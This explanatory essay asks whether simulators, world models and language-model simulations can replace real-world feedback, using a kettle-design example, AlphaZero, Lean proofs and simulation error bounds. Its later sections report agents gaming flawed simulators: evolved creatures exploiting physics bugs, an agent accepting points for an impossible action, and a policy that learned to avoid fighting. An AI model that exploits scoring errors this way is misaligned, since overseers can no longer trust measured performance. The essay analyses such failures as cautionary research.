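# Can AI Simulation Replace Feedback from the Real World?

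## What would it mean for a simulation to replace real feedback?

A simulation imitates a process so that people can learn how the real one would behave. Engineers have long used simulations where the real thing is slow, costly or dangerous. Pilots practise emergencies on the ground, and chip designers test circuits on a screen before anyone makes them. AI models can now imitate a scene in front of a camera, a computer's replies to commands, or a shopper's answers to a survey. This widens the old question of how much of what people, firms and AI systems learn from the world they could learn from simulations instead.

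People learn from the world through feedback loops, in which they act, observe the result and adjust their next action. *The Problem-Solving Process*, a text on product development, divides this loop into four steps. A developer thinks of a solution, builds a prototype of it and of the setting where people will use it, runs the prototype, and then analyses what went wrong. The prototype may be physical or virtual, so simulation already has a place in the loop. A simulator is any program that predicts how a system would respond to an action, whether programmers wrote it by hand or a computer derived it from data.

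### One kettle, three loops

Suppose a company is designing a new electric kettle. To find out whether it leaks, its engineers fill a prototype, boil it, tip it and look. This is a physical loop, because the answer comes from real water, steel and plastic. Many such tests are quick, but some faults take years to show. In May 2026, the US Consumer Product Safety Commission announced a recall of kettles with handles that could work loose. *ZWILLING J. A. Henckels Aktiengesellschaft Recalls Electric Water Kettles* (2026) reports that they were on sale from December 2019 to February 2026 and that the recall covered about 113,440 of them in the United States. The firm had received 163 reports of loose or detached handles, and one of a second-degree burn. That is around one report for every thousand kettles. Owners surely do not report every loose handle, but if the true rate was anywhere near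 that, an engineer who tried fifty of these kettles in ordinary use would most likely have found nothing wrong.

A kettle that works well may still not sell. In the social loop, the company gets its feedback from people by showing shoppers a design and a price and seeing what they do. A failed launch is expensive, so firms routinely ask a panel of consumers beforehand how likely they would be to buy, as Maier and colleagues (2025) explain in *LLMs Reproduce Human Purchase Intent via Semantic Similarity Elicitation of Likert Ratings*. The panel's answers are already a substitute for the ground truth, meaning the real outcome used to check a prediction, which here is the number of kettles that people buy and keep. A program that imitates the panel is one step further removed from that outcome, and it could match the panel perfectly while both were wrong about sales.

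The company then has to make the kettle at the planned cost and get it into shops, which depends on factory and sales staff who solve problems in their own way as they go. *How "Learning by Doing" is Done* (von Hippel and Tyre, 1995) is an unusually close study of the factory half of this organisational loop. It traced what went wrong after a computer manufacturer installed two new kinds of machine in its own factories. One inspected dots of solder paste on circuit boards, and the other placed components on the dots. Users met 27 problems serious enough to merit repair, and 22 of them surprised both users and developers. For example, the placing machine's camera had worked on the green sample boards in the laboratory but failed on light yellow boards in the factory. Factory staff knew that the colour varied but did not know that the developers would care, and the developers had not thought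 to ask. A kettle maker should expect similar problems, such as a lid-fitting machine that jams on lids from a second supplier.

### What the feedback is for

Feedback does several jobs, and a simulator that is good enough for one may be useless for another.

One use of feedback is to train a learner. In AI this often means reinforcement learning, a form of trial and error in which actions that earn higher scores become more likely. The learner may be an agent, an AI system that takes a series of actions towards a goal. Training changes its policy, the rule it uses to choose its next action. If the kettle factory wants a robot arm to fit lids, the arm tries a movement and scores 1 if the lid sits properly and 0 if it does not. The training program then shifts the policy towards the movements that scored 1. This can take thousands of attempts and many lids. *World Models as an Intermediary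 between Agents and the Real World* (Yang, 2026) argues that the time and resources needed for each attempt are now the main obstacle. AI agents have surpassed people in games, where a trial takes almost no time or resources, but have struggled more where one trial occupies a robot or a laboratory for days or months.

Testing a finished design takes fewer trials, but they have to be independent of whatever shaped the design. *The World Model and Spatial Intelligence Era* (Zhang, Wald and colleagues, 2026) describes how this goes wrong. If a simulator understates the risk of skidding in rain, a car trained in it may learn to drive too fast, and will then score well when tested in the same simulator. The kettle company could make the same mistake. If its software wrongly treats the handle's plastic as stiff at the boiling point of water, a handle designed with that software will also pass a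 test that uses it.

Revealing problems that nobody had thought of is harder. Von Hippel and Tyre sorted their 22 surprises by where the missing information had been while the machines were being designed. In 15 cases it already existed in the factory, and in 10 of those the designers had it too but hadn't realized it mattered. For instance, they knew that the factory used solder paste, but they tested with adhesive tape because using real solder would have required the laboratory to follow costly rules on hazardous materials. In the factory, components slid sideways off the firm mounds of paste.

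Von Hippel and Tyre say that, in principle, a complete and accurate copy of the factory would have made all 15 faults appear in the laboratory. But a complete copy is hard to make, because a circuit board has a colour, a weight, a flexibility and many other properties, and which of them matter depends on choices that engineers make halfway through the design. Board colour, for example, was irrelevant until someone decided to use a camera. Understanding AI's *Why I'm skeptical simulation can enable superintelligence* argues that rocket engineers who understood a failure well enough to write it into a simulator could probably just avoid it in the rocket, and that if they overlook a failure in the design, they will easily overlook it in the simulator too.

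The remaining seven surprises show that feedback also helps people update their beliefs as the world changes. In these cases, the information did not exist until after the machines were in place. Some months after the inspection machine arrived, engineers working on another part of the process made the plastic coating on the boards slightly thinner. The machine's laser began to pass through the coating and reflect off metal inside the board, which made its measurements unreliable. Even careful designers were unlikely to foresee this. A kettle maker faces the same problem when a supplier changes its plastic or a rival halves its price. *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* (Physical Intelligence Team at Shanghai AI Laboratory, 2026) raises the same difficulty for simulators built from recorded data. Physical systems keep changing, and the rare faults that matter most may be missing from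 the recordings.

### Three kinds of simulator

The oldest kind of simulator is hand-written. Programmers write down the rules, such as the equations for heat flow, the strength of steel or the layout of a production line, and the computer calculates what follows. Building one takes known science, measurements and a lot of specialist labour. Zhang and colleagues describe factory and city models of this kind as mature but slow to build. Some are digital twins, which match one particular machine, person or company. The kettle engineers would use a hand-written simulator to calculate how hot the handle gets. These simulators lack anything their programmers left out, which is one reason robots trained in them often do worse in the real world. Engineers call this loss the sim-to-real gap.

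A world model is a simulator learned from data that predicts the next state of an environment from its current state and an action. The real next state follows some rule *T*(*s*, *a*), where *s* is the current state and *a* is the action. Nobody can write this rule down in full, and the world model is an estimate of it that a computer fits to records of past states, actions and results. To learn inside the model, an agent also needs a score for its actions and a realistic supply of tasks, and Yang counts estimates of both as parts of the world model. The idea is older than AI, as the psychologist Kenneth Craik proposed in 1943 that people carry a small-scale model of reality in their heads and try out actions on it before they act.

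Developers build world models from images, video, sound and sensor recordings, together with records of actions and their outcomes. Those records are scarce. The web has plenty of videos of people pouring tea, but they don't include the motor commands a robot would need to do the same, and Zhang and colleagues note that developers mostly have to collect such data by running real machines. Even lifting a mug involves the geometry of the scene, the motion of the hand and the contact with the cup, as the roboticist Martin Hebert explains in ABC News' *All the world's a robot-staging ground for tech entrepreneurs building 'physical AI'* (2026). Researchers disagree about what counts as a "world model". Some apply the term to programs that generate convincing video, while others reserve it for programs that also keep track of what the picture does not show. The distinction matters because a video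 of a kettle pouring can look right even if more water comes out than the kettle held.

The newest kind of simulator is a language model, trained on vast amounts of text and then asked to respond as an environment or a person would. When it simulates a computer environment, it receives a command and writes what a real computer would have returned. The Qwen Team (2026), in *Qwen-AgentWorld*, trained a model for this on more than 10 million recorded interactions with real software environments. They call it a language world model, and it fits the definition of a world model, except that its world consists of text. Long, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *From Traces to Agentic Worlds*, gave an existing model a reference book compiled from old logs, without training it further. Such a simulator has to keep track of changes that never appear on the screen, which is difficult. *From Traces to Agentic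 Worlds* gives the example of an agent that deletes report.txt and sees no message. When the agent tries to open the file many steps later, the simulator must remember the deletion and return an error.

Language models were still poor at this in the first half of 2026. *EnvSimBench* (Liu, Hui and colleagues, 2026) tested seven leading models by giving them the current state of a software environment, a command and the code behind the command, and asking for the new state. The models were almost always right when the command changed nothing, but much less accurate when it changed something. DeepSeek-V3.2 got the new state exactly right in 22% of cases with one or two changes, and in 4% of cases with seven or more. These figures probably understate what is possible now, because the models answered without extended reasoning and stronger ones have appeared since. The pattern still matters because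 a simulator has to predict changes reliably to be useful.

To play a person, the model gets a description, perhaps of a shopper's age, income and home town, and a question about the kettle. Its answer rests largely on what people have written rather than on what they have bought. Maier and colleagues compared synthetic shoppers like these with 57 real surveys about personal care products, each with 150 to 400 participants. The simulated panels came close to the real ones in the spread of answers and the ranking of products.

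### Replace, reduce, or choose what to try first

People who say that simulation can replace real feedback may be making any of three claims, some much stronger than others.

People who say that simulation *replaces* real feedback may mean that someone acts on the simulated result without making a new observation of the real thing for that purpose. Von Hippel and Tyre mention flight simulators so accurate that an hour in one counts as an hour of flying. Every simulator depends on information already gathered from the world, whether measurements of an aircraft or text that people wrote, so replacement can only mean doing without further feedback.

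A weaker claim is that simulation *reduces* the amount of real feedback needed, though real trials still decide the final result. Yang proposes this for AI agents, which would practise mostly in a world model and use the real world sparingly, to collect data and check results. Product designers adopted a similar arrangement long ago. INFORMS's *GET IT WRONG THE FIRST TIME, SAYS HARVARD PROFESSOR* (1998) reports a study of chip designers by the management scientist Stefan Thomke. A new design is full of errors, and simulation finds them cheaply. As fewer errors remain, each one costs more to find by simulation, and at some point prototypes become the better choice. Thomke found that some designers switched too early because their allotted simulation time had run out.

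The most modest claim is that simulation only *helps choose what to try first*. The real test is still run at full size, but only on the options selected using the simulation. A company with forty kettle designs might have synthetic shoppers rank them, then put the best four before a human panel of the usual size. If the ranking is bad, the company may discard its best design and never find out, but no kettle goes on sale without being tested by people.

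A grade applies to a particular use of a simulator. The same stress calculation might replace a load test on the handle, reduce the number of prototypes that engineers have to boil, and be no help with a fault in the lid that nobody has imagined. The grade can also differ between groups of customers. *When Can You Trust Your Synthetic Users?* (Tigre and Souto, 2026) describes a company that forecasts demand for a new household product. If its synthetic panel contains too many young urban shoppers, the company can give them less weight. But reweighting won't fix a model that exaggerates how keen those shoppers are, so the company must then correct the answers against real ones or drop the panel. Even a panel judged trustworthy needs some human answers to the question being asked, so its grade on this scale is "reduces".

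There are two broad views on how far simulation can go. The first is that the real world follows physical rules much as chess follows its own, so a good enough simulator could supply most of the practice an AI system needs. Isaac King, a reader whose comment Understanding AI discusses, takes this view. In its strongest version, AI systems that do AI research would improve themselves inside data centres until they surpassed people in nearly every field, with hardly any help from the wider economy. *The Goodhart Singularity* (Reed, 2026) argues for the second view, that skill comes from practice on real problems and much of the necessary data does not exist until people respond to something new. People who hold this view expect progress in most fields to depend on deployment, the use of AI systems in real work, where people can observe the results.

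## When is practice in a simulation as good as the real thing?

Practice in a simulation is as good as the real thing when the simulator correctly computes the result of every action. Board games such as chess meet this condition because a short program can apply the rules without error, and nothing outside the rules affects who wins. A game that a computer plays against itself is therefore a real game of chess, and its result is ground truth.

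The AI company DeepMind built AlphaZero, a program that started with the rules of chess, Go and shogi (Japanese chess) and no human games. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) describes how it learned. For each position, a neural network estimates how promising each legal move is and how the game will end, from −1 for a loss to +1 for a win. The program uses these estimates to search possible continuations, and so chooses better moves than the network would alone. It plays both sides this way until the game ends and the rules determine the result. Training then shifts the network's move estimates towards the moves the search favoured, and its estimate of the outcome towards the actual result. The improved network plays the next games.

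AlphaZero began by playing random moves. After four hours of training, with thousands of specialised chips generating games, it was stronger than Stockfish, a champion chess program that people had refined by hand. In 100 games against Stockfish, the fully trained version won 28, drew 72 and lost none. It had also learned, on its own, the dozen openings that human players use most.

A later DeepMind program, MuZero, reached a superhuman level at the same three games and at many Atari video games without knowing the rules at the start, as Fortune (2020) reported. David Silver, who worked on both programs, explains in SciLogs' *How an algorithm became superhuman at Go* that the motive was to handle the many real problems that come without known rules, where a program has to learn how its environment works by acting in it. MuZero was a step towards such problems, but it still learned from games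 running on a computer, which produced the correct result of every move at almost no cost. When a robot or a drug company has to learn the rules by acting, each result costs money.

### Proofs that a computer can check

Mathematics offers the same kind of feedback once someone writes a proof in a formal language. The most prominent such language is Lean, a programming language in which each line of a proof must follow from earlier lines or basic axioms. A small piece of code called the kernel checks every step. In the words of Lean's chief architect, "Theorem Proving Is a Game" (de Moura (2026), in *Lean*, a conference talk). An AI system can attempt a proof, find out whether it is valid and try again without anyone reading the attempt.

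This helps explain how fast AI mathematics moved in autumn 2026. On 6 October OpenAI published results on 372 of the roughly 4,000 problems it had given to an unreleased model. The average result took about as much computing as three hours of thinking by ChatGPT Pro, according to OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*. On 20 November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 about how the prime numbers are distributed. He had found it with the company's model Claude. The proof is 17 million lines of Lean, too long for anyone to read, but within a day the Lean and Mathlib communities had certified both the statement and the proof, according to Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). They ran it through several independent checkers, some written in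 different programming languages, because a bug in one is unlikely to appear in another.

The checker can't be the whole explanation. When OpenAI released its results, only 127 of the 372 problems came with machine-checkable code, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI claims to have solved hundreds of long-standing maths problems* (2026). The code does matter, since the three papers that OpenAI withdrew all lacked it, as thezvi (2026) points out in *New Math from OpenAI*. But AI mathematics also starts from far more human work than AlphaZero did. In September, OpenAI had announced a solution to the Navier-Stokes problem, which asks whether the equations for fluid flow can break down. The European Mathematical Society (2026) noted that the solution closely followed a strategy suggested by three mathematicians, who had themselves built on decades of earlier progress.

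Lean also checks only what someone has written in Lean. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) show this with school algebra in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*. They wrote a faulty proof that *x*³ − *x*² − *x* + 1 is never negative when *x* is at least −1, factoring the expression as (*x* − 1)(*x* + 1)² instead of (*x* − 1)²(*x* + 1). When they asked ChatGPT to translate the proof into Lean, it returned a valid proof with the correct factors. Lean accepted it, which confirmed the theorem but not their original argument. They found similar mismatches between OpenAI's Navier-Stokes paper and its Lean code. For example, one estimate in the paper needs bounds on four extra derivatives of a function, while the closest theorem in the code needs five. According to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI's approach to mathematics does not add up*, Hansen still thinks the code contains a solution, though not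 quite the one in the paper.

A perfect proof also can't show whether the mathematics describes the world, because a proof checker can't supply measurements. In October OpenAI announced a proof that Yang-Mills theory, which physicists use for three of the four fundamental forces, is mathematically sound. Five physicists first had to check that the Lean code stated the right problem. Mint's *AI has proved that a theory underpinning fundamental physics is trustworthy* explains that physicists already trusted the theory because its predictions match measurements of real particles extremely well.

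### Is physics just a longer rulebook?

Isaac King thinks the real world differs from chess mostly in size. He was replying to Timothy B. Lee, the journalist who writes Understanding AI. Lee had argued that computers do so well at chess because it is deterministic and both players see everything, so a program can look many moves ahead. King compared the laws of physics to the rules of chess, answering that physics is deterministic too and its rules are relatively simple. He said real problems have many more possible moves but can be approached the same way, by simulating the physical world and training a neural network on what happens there.

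Lee accepted this for simple mechanical tasks. He objected that for harder ones, people need a lot of real data before they can build an accurate simulator. Suppose China's leader, Xi Jinping, wanted an AI system to find the best strategy for invading Taiwan. The system could play digital war games, but someone would have to tell it how many troops Taiwan has and where, whether its allies have secret weapons, how high soldiers' morale is and whether the American public would support a war. None of this can be worked out from the laws of physics. China also can't run a few practice invasions to check whether its simulator is accurate.

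King's other example, a rocket, looks more favourable to him because morale isn't involved. But engineers still need to know how rockets fail to decide what a simulator can safely leave out, because nobody can simulate a rocket atom by atom. For example, fuel that sloshes in its tank can push a rocket off course, and a simulator that treats the fuel as a fixed weight will never show this.

How far King's argument holds depends partly on how much computation it takes to run the rules. A litre of water in a kettle contains about 3 × 10²⁵ molecules, and programs that simulate individual molecules typically advance about a femtosecond (10⁻¹⁵ seconds) per step. Even if each molecule took only one calculation per step, which is far too few, simulating one second of boiling would take 3 × 10⁴⁰ calculations. A supercomputer that does 10¹⁸ calculations per second would need about 10¹⁵ years, more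 than 70,000 times the age of the universe.

Kettle engineers instead use equations for average temperature and flow, which ignore individual molecules and work very well. King's case is strongest where scientists have found such shortcuts, and AI may well find more. But using a shortcut means assuming that certain details don't matter, and somebody has to test that assumption against the real thing. Nobody has a shortcut for simulating a shopper or a soldier that is as reliable as the equations for heat.

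Starting conditions are a separate problem, and faster computers do nothing to solve it. A chess player can see every piece. A perfect physics simulator with unlimited computing power would still need to know where everything is before it could predict what happens next. Chaos makes this worse. In a chaotic system, tiny differences at the start grow until two almost identical situations have nothing in common. If an error doubles every day, measuring the start a thousand times more precisely buys only about ten more days of useful forecast, because ten doublings multiply an error by 1,024. (Mistakes in the simulator itself can grow in a similar way.)

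Even when a system is chaotic, a learner can predict some useful things about it. Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, use the Lorenz equations, a standard example of chaos. A learner can't predict the exact state of this system far ahead, but it can learn how often the system visits each region of possible states, which is enough for many purposes. For example, an engineer designing a bridge needs to know the range of winds it will face, but not the day the worst one will come. Knowing the range of possible wars is much less help to a general planning an invasion, who has to win one particular war.

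Lee is clearly right about the invasion. Whether he is right about the rocket depends on how much engineers already know, and he doesn't say how much real data would be enough. Information theory gives part of the answer.

### What computation can add to data

Let *W* be some fact about the world that people want to know. Let *D* be everything that went into a simulator, including measurements, textbooks and the equations its programmers wrote down, and let *S* be the simulator together with all its output. If the only route from the world to the simulator runs through *D*, the three form a chain:

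*W* → *D* → *S*

The data-processing inequality then states that

*I*(*W*; *S*) ≤ *I*(*W*; *D*)

Here *I*, the mutual information, measures how much knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another, on average. A simulator built from data contains no more information about the world than the data did. Running it a million times doesn't change this, and neither does adding random numbers unrelated to *W*.

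Suppose the kettle engineers want to know whether a new plastic softens at the boiling point of water, and they think yes and no are equally likely, so their uncertainty is one bit. If their data contain no information about the answer, then *I*(*W*; *D*) = 0, and a million simulated boils should not change those odds. They could settle the question by boiling water in one real kettle made of the plastic.

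However, the limit may be high. For a large language model, *D* includes a good part of what people have ever written, which may include a table of softening points for that very plastic. The inequality also applies to people, even an engineer who spends a year thinking about the same data, so it gives no reason to expect people to beat AI systems when neither can make new observations.

However, the inequality is a poor guide to how much a learner can gain. The rules of chess already determine the best move in every position, so according to the inequality, AlphaZero's training added almost no information. Yet it moved at random before training and beat the champion afterwards. Finzi and colleagues explain this by pointing to classical information theory's assumption that whoever holds the data has unlimited computing power. Such a learner would know every best move as soon as it read the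 rules, but a learner with limited computing power has to work the moves out and gains something by doing so.

Finzi and colleagues propose a measure of this gain, which they call epiplexity. Take some data *X* and consider every program *P* that can predict it within a time limit *T*. Each program has a cost in bits, which is its own length |*P*| plus the average number of bits needed to record *X* with the help of its predictions:

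|*P*| + E[log₂ 1/*P*(*X*)]

*P*\* is the program that minimizes the sum of the two terms. Its length, |*P*\*|, is the epiplexity of the data, which measures how much structure a learner with computing time *T* can extract. The other term, E[log₂ 1/*P*\*(*X*)], measures what still looks like noise to that learner. Both amounts depend on *T*, so the same data can hold different amounts of usable structure for learners with different computing time.

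The output of a good random-number generator has almost no epiplexity. A short program produced it, but a learner that doesn't know the generator's secret starting number finds nothing in it to learn. Conway's Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off according to a few simple rules about their neighbours, has much more. After the rules have run for long enough, shapes appear that travel across the grid and collide in regular ways. A learner with unlimited computing power could just run the rules, but one with less does better to study the shapes, and the program it ends up with can contain more than the rules did. So a simulation can produce new knowledge for a learner with limited computing power, as self-play did for AlphaZero.

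But epiplexity measures only how much structure there is to learn. Finzi and colleagues stress that it doesn't guarantee the structure will help with any particular task. It also doesn't guarantee that the structure is true of the world, since a simulator that wrongly treats the kettle's handle as stiff can still generate rich patterns for an AI system to study. Computation can work out what the data imply, which may save people years of effort, but it can't answer questions the data don't settle.

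Both situations occur in von Hippel and Tyre's study of new factory machines. In 10 of the 22 surprises, the designers already had the information but failed to see that it mattered. More computation might in principle have caught those faults. In seven others, the information did not exist until after the machines were installed, so no simulator built beforehand could have contained it.

### Can a simulation tell people something they did not put in?

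Philosophers of science were debating this question well before AI models could imitate people or scenes. *Experiments versus models* (Morgan, 2005) compares mathematical models in economics with laboratory experiments. Morgan argues that a model can surprise the economist who built it, but the economist can always trace the surprise back to something in the model. An experiment can also *confound*, or produce a result that existing theory can't explain.

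Morgan's example is a classroom market that the economist Edward Chamberlin described in 1948. He gave each participant a card with a price limit for buying or selling, and let them bargain. The average price was lower and there were more sales than standard theory predicted, and Chamberlin began to doubt that markets even tend towards the balance the theory described. If his rules had forced people to trade as the theory assumed, he would have got the predicted result and learned nothing. Morgan calls this danger over-taming. It also applies to simulated shoppers if their designer has told them to behave like shoppers in a textbook.

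Morgan also thinks that experiments support stronger conclusions because they use the same material as the world. Chamberlin's classroom had real people making decisions, while a model consists of mathematics. But Parker (2009), in *Does matter really matter?*, argues that a simulation study is itself a material experiment, and questions several claims about how much the material matters. Parke (2014), in *Experiments, Simulations, and Epistemic Privilege*, goes further and denies that experiments in general support stronger conclusions than simulations or surprise people more.

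The kettle example gives some support to the doubters. Fifty real kettles on a laboratory bench are made of exactly the right steel and plastic, but after a week of tests they have none of the wear that loosens a handle in its third year. The engineers might learn more from a good model of how the plastic ages. The philosopher Eric Winsberg argues that experiments and simulations differ in the reasons people have for trusting the result. An experimenter relies on the test kettles being like the ones in people's kitchens in the ways that matter, and a simulator's builder relies on knowing how to model heat and plastic. Either kind of reason can be strong or weak, so knowing which result came from an experiment and which from a simulation isn't enough to decide which to believe.

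## Why do small errors in a simulator matter so much?

Even engineers who know heat and plastic very well will get some details of a simulator slightly wrong. These small errors can lead to much larger mistakes in decisions, for three reasons. Errors add up over many steps. A search for the best option tends to pick options that the simulator overrates. And records of what people did may not show what would happen if they did something else.

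### Errors add up over many steps

Suppose the kettle company trains a robot arm to fit lids and gives it one point per lid. In the simulator, the arm works forever. The real arm has a 0.5% chance of jamming permanently after each lid. An engineer could easily miss this in a short test and call the simulator accurate.

Researchers compare policies by their *value*, the total reward a policy is expected to earn over time, with later rewards counting for less. A reward *t* steps away is multiplied by *g*ᵗ, where *g*, the discount factor, is between 0 and 1. With *g* = 0.99, an arm that never jams has a value of 1 + 0.99 + 0.99² + … = 100 points. In general, the sum is 1/(1 − *g*), which is called the effective horizon because it is roughly how many steps ahead still matter.

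The simulation lemma, which Michael Kearns and Satinder Singh introduced in 2002, limits how far a policy's simulated value can be from its real value. In the form that *Soft Deterministic Policy Gradient with Gaussian Smoothing* (2026) uses, with every reward between 0 and *R*ₘₐₓ, the difference is at most

*e*ᵣ/(1 − *g*) + *g* *e*ₚ *R*ₘₐₓ/(2(1 − *g*)²)

Here *e*ᵣ is the largest error in the simulator's predicted reward for any action in any state. For each state and action, the absolute differences between the real and simulated probabilities of every possible next state add up to a total, and *e*ₚ is the largest of these totals. For the arm, the simulated chance of carrying on is 1 instead of 0.995, and the simulated chance of jamming is 0 instead of 0.005, so *e*ₚ = 0.01. The simulated rewards are correct, so *e*ᵣ = 0. With *g* = 0.99 and *R*ₘₐₓ = 1, the bound is 49.5 points out of a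 possible 100.

The arm's real value is 66.9 points, so an error of only half a percentage point makes the simulator overrate it by 33.1. The arm is adapted from an example in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma* (Lobel and Parr, 2024), which proves that no simulator with errors of these sizes can be off by more than 33.1 points. The original lemma gives a higher figure because it adds another 0.01 of misplaced probability at every step, even after the total exceeds 1, although a real arm that has jammed can't jam again.

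The length of the task matters as much as the size of the error. With *g* = 0.9, the effective horizon is only 10 steps, and the same *e*ₚ can shift the value by at most 0.45 points out of 10, or less than 5%. *A Survey on Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2022) points out that the effect of wrong next states grows with the square of the effective horizon. Reward errors are less serious because their effect grows only in proportion to the horizon. With *g* = 0.99, an error of 0.01 in every reward would change the arm's value by at most 1 point.

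These figures all describe the worst case, and the real error is often smaller. *On Training in Imagination* (Timor, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues, 2026) tested a related bound on 525 simple control problems. The bound held in every problem, but in the typical one it was about 65 times the real error. In a few problems the real error came within about 0.1% of the bound, so the worst case does occur.

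Errors do less harm in systems that shrink them, unlike chaotic ones. If a simulator starts the water two degrees too warm, the simulated kettle still reaches the boiling point. Errors also do less harm in states that the policy rarely reaches. Random errors in the reward tend to cancel out. Timor and colleagues show that averaging over more runs reduces the effect of this noise but not of bias. If a camera misjudges one lid in twenty at random, the arm needs more practice but learns the right thing. The arm may learn to tilt lids to the left, however, if the camera always accepts lids that tilt that way.

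### A search for the best finds the mistakes

Suppose the company's software generates 1,000 handle designs and a simulator scores them all. Each score is the design's true quality plus an error. True quality follows a bell curve around 0 with a standard deviation (a measure of spread) of 1. The errors follow the same curve and are unrelated to quality, so the scores are neither too high nor too low on average.

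The top design will score about 4.6, but its true quality will be only about 2.3. Adding two independent quantities with a standard deviation of 1 gives scores with a standard deviation of √2, or 1.41. The highest of 1,000 draws from a bell curve lies, on average, 3.24 standard deviations above the middle, and 3.24 × 1.41 is about 4.6. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, give the formula for how much of a high score is real. With both averages at zero, the expected true quality is

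score × Var(quality)/(Var(quality) + Var(error))

where Var, the variance, is the square of the standard deviation. Both variances are 1 here, so half the score is real and the other half is luck.

*Robustness to fundamental uncertainty in AGI alignment* (2018) explains that a company that always invests in the project with the highest predicted return will, on average, earn less than it predicted, even if its predictions are right on average across all projects. Decision theorists call this the optimiser's curse. It is one form of Goodhart's law, the economist Charles Goodhart's 1975 observation that statistical patterns tend to break down once people use them to control something. *Embedded Agency* (2019) lists the optimiser's curse as one of at least four ways this happens.

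This form of the problem is fairly mild. The company can halve its scores to get forecasts that are right on average, and the winning design is still far better than a typical one. Testing more designs even helps, since the highest-scoring of a million would score about 6.9 and have a true quality of about 3.4.

Rare but very large errors are more dangerous. Suppose a bug in the simulator adds 10 points to one of the 1,000 designs. That design will almost certainly win, but its true quality will be 0 on average, so the company might as well have picked a design at random. The result can also be worse than a random pick. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (Majka and El-Mhamdi, 2025) gives an example in which very large errors are fairly common and tend to fall on the worst options. In that example, the more strictly one selects for a high score, the closer the true quality gets to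 the lowest possible.

Such bugs are an old problem. In the 1990s, the computer artist Karl Sims used simulated evolution to breed virtual creatures that could swim. His simulator calculated motion with a simple method that worked well for typical movements, but evolution found ways of swimming that exploited its errors, according to *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (2018). Simulators made from language models have similar bugs. *Sample-Efficient Learning from Agent Experience* (2026) describes one that replied, in a text game, that dancing was impossible but awarded ten points for it anyway. The agent treated this as a success.

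Fixing bugs one by one won't remove the problem entirely. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) calls a simulator exploitable if one policy scores higher than another in the simulator but lower in the real world. If a learner can adjust its policy freely in small steps, every imperfect simulator is exploitable, except in special cases, such as when its errors leave the ranking of all policies unchanged. This is because, unless a policy's simulated and real values always rise and fall together, some adjustment will raise one and lower the other. The result holds even if the learner considers only policies close to the best.

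The theorem doesn't show that a learner will find such a pair of policies, or that the difference between them will be large. The paper therefore works out how long a task can be before a serious reversal becomes possible. In the lid-fitting example, if the company can tolerate reversals of up to one point, the formula gives a safe horizon of about 15 steps, far short of the 100 the company cares about.

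*Learning in Dreams, Winning in Reality* (Kieto, 2026) gives an example of exploitation. Kieto built a world model of a video game in which two teams of five heroes fight over towers, trained a policy only inside the model, and then tested it in the real game. The first policies won no real games. After Kieto changed the rewards, a later policy won about a third of its games from one side of the map. With more training, its real wins fell from about 30 in 60 games to eight or fewer within four to six updates.

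The policy was learning to stop fighting, because the simulator gave too much reward for staying safe and the scoring punished deaths. Nothing that Kieto measured inside the simulator gave a useful warning of this. When Kieto tested the world model on the kind of games it had learned from, it predicted the right number of fallen towers. In games played by the trained policy, it predicted 1.79 times as many as really fell. A simulator can therefore pass a test on old data and still fail in the situations that a new policy learns to reach.

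The optimiser's curse also affected the choice between policies. The policy that looked best after 60 real games had won 45% of them, but it won only 34% of 300 new real games. Real tests can therefore mislead too when people use the same results to choose a policy and to judge it.

### Seeing is different from doing

Some errors don't show up in any comparison between the simulator and the records. Suppose a shop normally sells 100 kettles a week at $40. In holiday weeks it cuts the price to $30 and sells 180. It has never cut the price in an ordinary week or kept the full price in a holiday week.

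The lower price may have caused the 80 extra sales. Or people may buy more kettles as holiday presents and would have paid the full $40. Both explanations fit the records, so both lead to the correct guess of 180 sales for any past week with a discount. But they lead to different predictions for an ordinary week in March if the shop cuts its price to $30. If the discount caused the extra sales, the shop would sell 180 kettles and take in $5,400 instead of its usual $4,000. If the holidays caused them, it would sell 100 and take in $3,000.

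The computer scientist Judea Pearl calls these two kinds of question seeing and doing. In *Theoretical Impediments to Machine Learning With Seven Sparks from the Causal Revolution* (2018), he writes the first as *P*(*y* | *x*), the probability of *y* when someone observes *x*, and the second as *P*(*y* | do(*x*)), the probability of *y* when someone makes *x* happen. The shop wants to know the discount's treatment effect, which is the change in sales it causes compared with no discount. That is a question about doing, and more of the same records would not answer it.

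Sometimes people can work out the effect of doing from what they have seen. If holidays were the only thing that affected both the discounts and the sales, Pearl's formula for the shop would be

*P*(sales | do(discount)) = Σ *P*(sales | discount, type of week) × *P*(type of week)

where the sum covers ordinary and holiday weeks. In other words, the shop should compare prices within each type of week and then average the results. But the formula needs the sales for a discount in an ordinary week, and the shop has no such week on record.

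Pearl also describes a third kind of question, *imagining*, which asks what would have happened if someone had acted differently. For example, would a customer who bought a kettle at $30 have paid $40? Even a perfect experiment can't settle this directly, because the same customer can't face both prices at the same moment.

A world model has the same difficulty, because somebody chose each action in its training data for a reason. If that reason also affects the result but is missing from the data, the model will attribute the reason's effect to the action. A model of the shop trained without calendar data would predict 180 sales from any discount. *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* therefore requires a useful world model to predict both which observations tend to occur together and how its environment changes when someone intervenes.

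Language models complicate the argument because they learn from more than passive records. Their training text includes reports of people doing things, such as price trials, drug trials, failed recipes and successful repairs. Pearl counts randomised trials as a source of knowledge about the effects of actions. So a language model may well know how discounts affected kettle sales in other shops, though it still has to judge whether those shops were similar enough to this one. Pearl treats that as a separate problem, which also takes knowledge of causes to solve. His 2018 claim that no learning machine could answer questions about new interventions now looks dated. Language models have since done very well on tests of causal reasoning, but researchers disagree about how they do it, as Richens and Everitt note in *Robust agents learn causal world models* (2024).

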